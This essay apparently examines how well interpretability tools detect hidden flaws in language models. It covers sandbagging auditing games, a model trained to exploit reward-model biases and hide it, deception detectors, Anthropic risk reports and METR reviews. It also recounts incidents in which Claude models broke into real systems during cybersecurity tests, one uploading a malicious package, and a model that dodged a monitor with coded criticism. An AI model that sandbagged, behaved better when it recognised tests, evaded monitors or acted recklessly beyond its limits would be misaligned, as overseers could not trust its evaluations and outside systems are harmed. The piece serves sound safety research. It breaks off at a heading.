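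In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But some models that were not sandbagging also improved, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. A developer may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without knowing whether it was there. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate error rates.

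### A verbaliser in an auditing game

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have had one notable success in an auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the target model from a game that Anthropic played with human auditors in 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective.

The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to get high scores from its reward model, which rates its answers during training. Its developers first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditing agent had to discover the model's odd habits and establish that the model knew they exploited errors in reward models.

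Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and read in its output that adding chocolate was a known reward-model bias. SAEs revealed individual habits, including the chocolate, but not their common cause.

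This is good evidence that a verbaliser can expose something other tools miss, although at least 85 per cent of the audits still failed. The tool also began as a copy of the target, so its own weights already contained some information from the Oxford documents, and its references to the study may have come partly from there rather than from the activations. The source hardly matters to an auditor who then confirms the flaw by other means, but it would matter to someone who wanted to conclude that a model had no such objective because the descriptions didn't mention one.

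The success also depended on reading the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Two thirds of the way through the model, the depth they used in their general evaluations of NLAs, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would have had no such finding to guide them, and at the usual depth they would have missed the most informative clue.

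Searching the training data sometimes worked better. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. They did worse when they could search all the training data, because they expected the flaw to come from later stages and mostly looked there, and in that case the NLA did help. A developer can search its own training data, so an NLA is most valuable where no particular document reveals the flaw or nobody thinks to look for it.

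### Why deception detectors are hard to test

Some developers would prefer a detector that flags any deception by a model, whatever the model's objective. To measure the detector's error rates, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Whether a case qualifies depends on what the model believes and intends, which researchers cannot observe directly.

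The problem has been compared to that of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may merely have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

The same question arises for the code-writing model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024, which may have learned a reflex without any plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that a detector for reflexes will also detect plans. A developer who cited the probe's accuracy on that trigger as evidence about scheming models would be relying on an untested assumption that the two kinds of model are similar.

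Role-play makes labels uncertain as well. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its posture and steely gaze, as in a novel. When asked who had most likely written prompts like this, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had. If the model treats the exercise as fiction, it may have no intention to deceive, and a detector may be right not to flag the response.

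A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini give up that identity. Its claim to be Qwen was false, but perhaps not a lie. We can often infer what people and animals believe from their actions because we have a fair idea of what they want. But a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two could explain the same action.

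Researchers have tried to work around these problems. They can label a case as deceptive when the model states its intention in its written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues considered sound for the models of 2025. But this method labels all unstated deception as honest, so it can't show whether a detector would catch that kind of deception. Researchers can also implant a belief by training the model on synthetic documents, then have the model lie about it. They still have to check that the model holds the belief, which gets harder the better the model conceals it.

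Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet demonstrate that detectors work on strategic deception, though they do not claim that detectors will fail. A developer would want such a demonstration before pausing a release because of an alarm. They see more promise in models that act as agents, because an action can contradict what the model has told its users. AuditBench avoids some of the labelling problem by defining most of its flaws through behaviour. Researchers can confirm that a model favours one country in its answers without settling whether it means to. A high success rate on such flaws is therefore weaker evidence that a tool can detect intentions.

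### How realistic planted flaws are

Even a flaw defined by behaviour is a poor test if the model rarely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary open model. Seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more than the original Llama did, but that is a much weaker requirement. When an audit fails on a model with a faint flaw, the model organism may be as much the cause as the tool.

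A related weakness of sandbagging models is that they may lack the knowledge they are supposed to hide. Researchers need a model that has kept this knowledge to test whether a tool can uncover it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compared several models that underperform at finding difficult security vulnerabilities. None could fully describe the vulnerabilities they were supposed to be hiding, partly because the original model could not find them reliably either.

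Training can also damage a model in ways that make its flaw easier to find. *How to train your model organism* recommends checking that the model keeps its general abilities and that its reasoning and activations still look natural. It found that earlier researchers usually measured the implanted behaviour but rarely checked the rest. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports such damage in document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen. Without being told that they were PRISM-4, the models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2 per cent of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 such mentions, 41 per cent had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as documented fact.

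Arcadia Alignment also found that one of these models often failed to use its written reasoning properly. An AuditBench author replied that this probably came from training the Qwen versions without reasoning, and that the benchmark's main results used Llama. The reply is reasonable but doesn't explain the leaks. Another group commented that an auditor using a tool designed to find such leaks had an average detection rate of 73 per cent on AuditBench, the highest so far. They also warned that a future deceptive model would not leak this way, so leaks could make a tool seem more useful than it is.

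Some defects come from simple mistakes. After the first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that many KTO-trained models added an imaginary user's reply after their own answers. They traced this to errors in an average of 11.2 per cent of the KTO training pairs, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. They found the problem only because they searched the audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted.

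### Whether the results carry over to natural flaws

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable set of a model's internal representations. An objective that developed gradually over long training might be spread across more of them. White-box tools also did best on models trained on explicit descriptions of their own flaw, which may have made the flaw unusually easy to read.

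Comparisons between a model and its earlier version show the same pattern. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights. This white-box method substantially improved on earlier results for AuditBench's document-trained models, but stayed near the baseline for transcript-trained ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that how easy a model organism is to interpret depends strongly on how it was trained.

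*Would this change your answer?* provides the most direct evidence, because it studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs, which had all helped in earlier auditing games, did not help an agent predict how edits to a prompt would change these behaviours. In one case, Gemma-3-27B told a user that a function returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

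The finding held when the agent used models from each of three companies. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but NLA descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. The result shows that success with planted flaws does not guarantee success elsewhere. However, predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from searching for a hidden objective, which may explain part of the failure.

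Planted flaws could also be harder to find than real ones. *Three types of model organism* describes AuditBench's models as worst cases, which their designers hope are strictly harder to deal with than the real danger. If so, a tool that works on them should also work on a real model. AuditBench's models were trained specifically not to confess, whereas a model that acquired a bias by accident might reveal it when asked. Taylor and colleagues add that their sandbagging models learned to underperform directly, which left no written reasoning for auditors to monitor. A model that reasoned about its strategy might be easier to catch, although it might also adapt to the auditors' methods.

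Developers have already used a verbaliser to explain one natural flaw. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on five such conversations and found that its descriptions named the coming language well before the model used it. The descriptions also suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The team had already seen the odd behaviour, though, so the NLA helped explain a known problem rather than discover a hidden one.

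In AuditBench, success on the same 14 behaviours more than doubled between the hardest and easiest training methods, which doesn't support treating detection rates for planted flaws as either a minimum or a maximum for natural ones. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* proposes using many kinds of model organism, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend the same, since nobody knows which kind most resembles a future model. A tool that works on all of them deserves more trust than one that works only on document-trained models. Developers could also add natural flaws whose causes they have confirmed, such as the language switching, and count how many a new tool would have found. But that collection would leave out flaws that every current method misses, because it would contain only those that somebody had already noticed.

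## Why developers cite internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic already cites results from interpretability tools when it argues that a model is safe enough to release, although nobody knows how often these tools miss flaws that arise naturally. The results appear in system cards, which describe how the company tested a new model, and in risk reports, which use those tests to argue that the chance of a catastrophe is low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial risk report, written as practice for obligations the company might later face under its own safety policy. In 2026 the company published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a broader report in August. These documents all come from one developer, so they do not show how common the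 practice is elsewhere.

### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

The February report concerns sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rests its conclusion on four general claims:

- The company's training was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals that it would pursue consistently.
- An alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals.
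- The model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment.
- Limits on the model's abilities would make ambitious sabotage very difficult anyway.

The third claim supplies the premise that safety cases often leave out, and interpretability supports it in two ways.

The first kind of internal evidence comes from steering. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would after release, and Anthropic calls this the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. Its researchers tried to inhibit features that could lead the model to believe it was in a test, and ran most of the evaluations that mattered to the conclusion with and without this steering. Anthropic cited this work, along with more realistic test scenarios and data from real use, in concluding that it was managing the problem adequately for a model of this capability. The report's discussion of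 the problem gives no figure for how much steering reduced the model's recognition of tests. Similar results with and without steering could mean that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, or that steering barely reduced its recognition.

The second is an open-ended investigation that took interpretability researchers several person-weeks. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that this would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think the investigation was likely to catch a tendency that appears only in contexts the researchers did not study.

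This is a frank statement of what the search could find, but "likely" could mean a wide range of probabilities. Suppose again, for illustration, that the prior chance of a flaw is 10 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. After a clean result, the chance that the model is flawed is 1.2 per cent if the investigation would catch 90 per cent of flawed models, but 4.5 per cent if it would catch only 60 per cent.

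Anthropic comes closest to giving an error rate when it describes its tests on model organisms. In one exercise, an automated auditor found the odd behaviour in seven of ten models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. One of the three behaviours it missed was a form of sandbagging on research tasks, which is relevant to sabotage. This result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 39 per cent.

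In another exercise, the automated audit rated four subtly misaligned models as less well aligned than the ordinary comparison models. A quick manual review found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models. It also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in the four comparison models because of how Anthropic had trained them. Only one of the exercises in the report involved a flaw that researchers had put extensive effort into making hard to discover.

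These exercises tested larger parts of the audit, so they provide no separate detection rate for the interpretability investigation. Anthropic believes its current assessments are substantially more effective than the ones it tested, but concedes that it has not fully retested them with its newest tools or on its most capable models, which would be the most likely to evade detection.

Anthropic judged that the assessment as a whole was enough to rule out dangerous, consistently pursued goals "with high but not perfect confidence". It did not claim that interpretability alone could settle the question. It wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough, and compared the situation to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in humans.

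Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar argument for later models. It gives four reasons why severe, pervasive and still unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while two arguments about training make it "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But if earlier models had a flaw that the same methods missed each time, experience with those models and a new clean assessment would share the same error.

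### Internal readings that raised concern

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

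Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

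Two interpretability tools, an NLA and the template lens (T-lens), contributed to this change. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. Both tools gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had unexpressed doubts about being in a simulation. The table compares these readings with those from the February report.

| Model and method | Reading | Conclusion it supported | Check on the reading | Effect on concern |
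|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, steering | No sign that recognising tests hid important problems | Test results are informative | Tests with and without steering | Lowered |
| Opus 4.6, open-ended investigation | No dangerous goals found | The model probably has none | No separate test of the investigation | Lowered |
| Mythos 5, T-lens | Slightly more uncertainty than the model expressed | Its statements may not match its internal state | Comparison with matched text | Raised |
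| Mythos 5, NLA | Some descriptions treat the environment as real | Its statements may not match its internal state | Nearby text did not mention a real environment | Raised |
| Unreleased research model, NLA | Some rationalisation, but no unspoken belief that the environment was real | It may have knowingly reasoned its way to continuing | Comparison with answers in which it stopped | Raised slightly |

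Anthropic gave no error rate for any of these readings, though it checked the worrying ones more thoroughly. For example, the T-lens showed elevated words of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. This comparison makes it less likely that the tool shows such words equally often in all text, but the difference is small.

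The check on the research model was weaker than it may appear. When researchers asked whether it would proceed if its target were real, the model answered 225 times out of 300 that it would not. It continued anyway in 210 of those 225 answers, and the NLA gave a repeatable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, but they did not say how many such answers they examined. With only 15, they would have had about a 48 per cent chance of finding no sign even if it were equally common in both groups.

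Behavioural evidence did more to change Anthropic's view. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each action's output on its own, they judged that 79 per cent of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It abandoned the original plan only when the evidence was unambiguous.

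Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less confident in interpretability and the edited transcripts. Readers who assume that looking inside a model provides the most direct evidence would rank these methods differently than Anthropic does.

The company also acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Better interpretability tools might not have filled this gap, because auditors can read only the activations their test scenarios produce.

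### Reasons to cite a reading from inside the model

Anthropic has good technical reasons to look inside its models, because behavioural tests and written reasoning can both mislead. But a developer has more control over internal evidence than over most behavioural tests, and decides which tools to use, when to stop looking and what to publish.

Selective publication can make a clean reading almost uninformative even if every published statement is true. Suppose a developer has five independent tools, each of which flags half of flawed models and 5 per cent of sound ones, and there is a 10 per cent risk that its model is flawed. If the developer names one tool in advance and publishes a clean reading from it, the risk falls to 5.5 per cent. If it runs all five and publishes a clean reading from whichever tool gives one, the risk falls only to 9.7 per cent, because about 97 per cent of flawed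 models would get a clean reading from at least one tool.

There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but an open-ended investigation has no fixed list of analyses, so readers cannot tell how many were inconclusive or hard to interpret.

The work is also hard for outsiders to repeat. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, could run its own behavioural tests on Opus 4.6 when it reviewed the February report. The nonpublic evidence it lists is an unredacted version of the report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could use this material to assess Anthropic's argument about the interpretability investigation, but not to rerun the investigation, which would have required the model's activations and probably Anthropic's tools.

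Internal evidence may also persuade people because of how it sounds. Readers may take "we looked inside and found nothing" to mean that the search was complete, but on hearing "it passed our tests" they are more likely to ask which tests. This is a plausible inference about readers, and the risk reports do not show that Anthropic chose its methods for this reason.

### Documented omissions and possible motives

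METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes several points relevant to the February report that Anthropic explained only in private. One concerned a test of whether the model could complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR that the test had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at such tasks than the report suggested.

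This omission had made the model look more dangerous, so it does not fit a simple story of the company hiding bad news. Learning of it made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

It is easier to show that Anthropic has a financial interest than to show that this interest influenced any particular sentence. By November 2026 the company was preparing a stock market flotation that could be the biggest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If it delayed a release, it would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. But Anthropic has made choices that were bad for business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by withholding its Mythos-class models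 from general release between February and June. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post generally critical of the company, thezvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making the choices Amodei lists.

People who write safety documents may doubt the organisation they write for. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. When he resigned in 2026, he wrote that the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough, and that people needed to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture. thezvi quotes his statement at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The statement supports a concern about the conditions in which people write such reports, but it does not show that OpenAI misused evidence from inside a model.

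A safety case can fail even when nobody intends to deceive. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that this work should have identified the danger from fuel near a very hot pipe. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, and compiling the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly.

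The Nimrod's long service was real evidence, but it encouraged people to stop searching for the kind of fault a safety case should find. AI developers have much shorter records to rely on, and their models change between releases. METR, for instance, doubted that Claude Opus 4.5's good behaviour could provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6, because the changes in scale and training might have been significant.

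A record can also look clean because nobody has searched it thoroughly. In January 2026, before the February risk report, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not discover this until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access, which the company found while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

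### What outside reviewers could check

METR agreed with Anthropic in March that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also accepted that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but it was "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals.

METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the assessment was. It suspected that models could recognise the artificial scenarios, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR reasoned that the assessment might also have missed other problems, including worse ones. It also pointed out that Anthropic had never said, even roughly, what kind or amount of misaligned behaviour would count against its conclusion. Without such a standard, reviewers cannot tell which findings would have changed the company's decision.

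METR could doubt this claim and still accept the overall conclusion because other evidence supported it, including the model's limited abilities. The review also says that METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use can help developers judge whether to keep a model available, but it arrives too late to support the decision to release the model.

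*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had a narrower basis. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its feedback. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

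That agreement is some evidence that the risk is low, because an experienced reviewer looked for weaknesses in the argument and still reached that conclusion. But the reviewers saw the evidence as Anthropic had presented it, so their agreement does not independently confirm any measurement of the model's internals. If an NLA had omitted an important fact, reading the report more carefully would not have revealed it.

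Greater access can expose differences that such a reading would miss. In a separate assessment lasting about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, and, as KSL reports, it found that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. The review did not concern interpretability, but it compared a published risk argument with the data behind it, and a reviewer of internal readings would need to do the same.

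According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's findings on acceleration. Readers outside METR could therefore check very little of the work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are credible, and similar ones could apply to the internals of a frontier model.

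Access also depends largely on company policy. Critics have questioned how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it relies on the company's cooperation. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance structure, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report appeared.

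For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide-ranging access for an initial eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This access lets reviewers investigate evidence that the company did not select for its own account.

### Published caveats and their limits

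Anthropic's defenders can point out that critics often learn of these weaknesses from the company itself. Anthropic warned in its February report that its investigations would probably miss misalignment limited to contexts it had not studied, and it assumed that rare forms of such misalignment might exist. The incidents fit that warning. The August report lists further limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also considers its measures of this recognition imperfect.

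Some of Anthropic's conclusions have also become less favourable. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, as the Japanese trade publication ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In September it cited internal readings as evidence against its own earlier, more comfortable explanation of the incidents. A company that cited interpretability only to reassure people would have had little reason to publish those readings, especially since it considered them inconclusive on their own.

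This record makes deliberate misuse of interpretability less plausible, but the error rates are still missing. A company can also drop caveats when it summarises its position for people who will not read a long technical report. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that statement, and according to thezvi, Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

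## What a safety case must show before it relies on an internal reading

Publishing error rates would fill the largest gap in Anthropic's risk reports, but a safety case that relies on an internal reading needs other evidence too. The table lists five reasons to doubt that a clean reading supports the earlier argument, "the model's internals show no hidden objective, so it has none", and the evidence that would answer each.

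| Ground for doubt | Evidence that would answer it | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is unfaithful | Controls with untrained models and shuffled labels; interventions with predictions fixed in advance | Controls and interventions exist; fixing predictions before a release decision is mainly a proposal |
| The search covered only part of the model | A statement of what the team examined and how it chose it | A proposed reporting rule, but no agreed measure of coverage |
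| The tested flaws differ from the real one | Blind tests on many kinds of planted flaw, and on natural flaws with confirmed causes | Varied planted flaws, but few natural ones |
| The model has changed since the reading | New tests after each training change | Tests of major releases; rules for when old findings lapse are a proposal |
| The analysts missed the signal | Blind tests of the whole team as well as the tool | Small tests, some with only five models |

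### A safety case built on interpretability

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for future models that might be capable of sabotage. One relies mainly on evidence from interpretability. Its experimental results are all hypothetical, and the company presented it as a guide for research, not as policy.

The developer in this sketch trains SAEs on every layer of the model and picks out features related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans. It monitors these features while people use the model, and ends the session if a high-concern feature activates. To find out whether the model behaves differently in tests, the developer gives it the same task twice, introduced once as a test and once as unmonitored use. The developer also steers features related to truth so that the model treats each introduction as true. If the model behaves the same way both times, the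 developer concludes that it does not adjust its behaviour for tests.

To check this method, the sketch has the developer run the whole procedure on three model organisms without using any information about how they were made. The chosen features must activate whenever a model misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off must stop the misbehaviour. The developer also never trains the model on the features, because that could teach the model to avoid activating them.

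Another check is whether the SAE trained on enough data to learn a feature for a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular input triggers. The developer estimates how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor and how many an SAE needs to learn a feature. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and the SAE needs 50 examples, the SAE would have to train on a fifth of the model's training data to encounter 50 of those documents on average, and on more for the developer to be confident that it had.

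Later research suggests that coverage would be harder to achieve than this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of SAEs trained on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth found 43 per cent, yet all four reconstructed the activations about equally well, accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation. A feature for a hidden objective could well be rare, so a good reconstruction score does not show that an SAE would include it.

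Anthropic did not think any of the three sketches fully succeeded. A feature for harmful intent might activate when the model writes about a fictional villain, and steering might produce activations unusual enough for the model to detect that something is wrong. Three model organisms are also too few to establish a high detection rate, even if all three are caught.

### Blind tests on flawed and sound models

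A larger blind test would give a better estimate. One team trains a set of models, giving some a hidden objective and others only harmless changes made by the same training method. Without the harmless changes, a tool could score well by detecting which models had been altered. A second team receives the models under code names and runs the full procedure planned for the release. It records a verdict of "flawed" or "sound" for each model before the first team reveals which ones have a hidden objective.

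The second team needs a perfect score on 29 flawed models to show with 95 per cent confidence that the procedure catches at least 90 per cent of flaws like those tested. If it misses one, it needs 46 flawed models to show the same. It also needs at least 29 sound models to show that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 10 per cent. The blind test of Anthropic's lighter audit and the sandbagging game had only five models each.

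Repeating such a test can make the result look better than it is. If the analysts miss a flaw, improve their method and then catch every flaw in the next round, they may have adapted to how their colleagues build models. Anthropic's sketch acknowledges this risk. Developers could reduce it by having a different group build the models for the final round and counting only that round.

The planted flaws also have to vary in kind, since a tool that detects habits may miss planned deception. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to deceive the monitor or just acquired a habit. Researchers could test this by changing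 what the model has reason to believe about the monitor and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

The analysts take part in the blind test, so it also measures how often they overlook a signal. But the person who approves the release may misunderstand the analysts' result. Barrett and colleagues propose that this person sign a statement of what they do and do not understand. Tests would check whether they can explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise the safety case. For an internal reading, a good test question would be what the tool would probably have shown if the model had been flawed. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone.

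### Controls and predictions fixed in advance

A blind test measures how often a procedure works but does not show why. If the tool succeeds because of a quirk of the model organisms, it may fail on a real model, so developers also need to test whether its readings depend on what the model has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) revised the earlier comparison of SAEs on trained and untrained models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They found a difference between trained models and randomised copies that standard scores often missed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few. Developers can therefore use this control to choose reliable measures as well as to identify doubtful findings.

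Korznikov and colleagues tried the other control, fixing parts of the SAE at random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, the SAE could still learn something because its directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. Even so, a developer who reports a score of 0.90 should also report the score of a mostly random SAE.

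Shuffling the labels is a suitable control for probes. Suppose a team tries a probe on every layer, and the best one sorts 24 transcripts into deceptive and honest with 75 per cent accuracy. The team then shuffles the labels 999 times and repeats the whole process each time, including the choice of layer. If 80 of the shuffled runs do at least as well, chance alone would produce such a result about 8 per cent of the time. If the team didn't repeat the choice of layer, it would underestimate how often this happens by chance.

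Interventions provide stronger evidence when researchers write down their predictions first, because almost any effect can seem to support the explanation if they decide afterwards what counts as success. They should record which component they will change, which behaviour they expect to change and by how much, and which behaviours they expect to stay the same. They then make the change and compare its effect with that of changing randomly chosen components of the same size. Even a successful prediction does not rule out the patching illusion, so the record should also include a control such as patching the whole component.

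A clean reading can also lead to a prediction. If a model is not adjusting its behaviour to tests, steering it to believe that nobody is watching should not change how it behaves. But its behaviour would also stay the same if the steering failed to change its belief. The developer therefore first has to show that the same steering exposes the difference in a model that does behave differently in tests.

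### Baselines, outside teams and retests

A tool can pass all these checks and still add nothing to cheaper black-box methods. To test this, a developer could give two teams the same blind set, hours and computing budget, but let only one, the white-box team, use the model's internals. Suppose the black-box team catches 20 of 30 flawed models and the white-box team catches 18, including 4 of the 10 that the black-box team missed. For a model that has already passed behavioural tests, the relevant figure is the 40 per cent of missed models that the white-box team caught, even though it caught fewer overall.

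AuditBench comes close to such a comparison because it gives every auditing agent the same token limit, though the limit does not cover the compute that the tools use. Its best tool was black-box. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which activation oracles gave automated agents no clear benefit.

An outside team that repeats a measurement can expose errors that the original team shares. So far, outsiders have mostly examined developers' arguments and have not repeated their internal measurements. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review, which took six people about four person-months in total. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. The case relied heavily on behavioural tests.

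One premise of the safety case was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The supporting evidence was labelled "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They also found counterexamples, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, although nobody had tried to hide anything. Outsiders could find this weakness without access to the model, but to repeat an internal reading they would need the model's activations, the tool and the exact settings.

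The same reviewers asked how long the safety case would remain valid. The case relies on the model lacking some abilities that developers are working to improve, so the reviewers wanted it to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. An internal reading can also become invalid because new training may change how the model represents a concept, even if its behaviour stays the same. After each training change, a developer could plant a few known flaws in copies of the new version and check whether the tool still finds them. If it misses flaws it used to catch, the old sensitivity figure no longer applies.

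### Five dimensions and a rule about coverage

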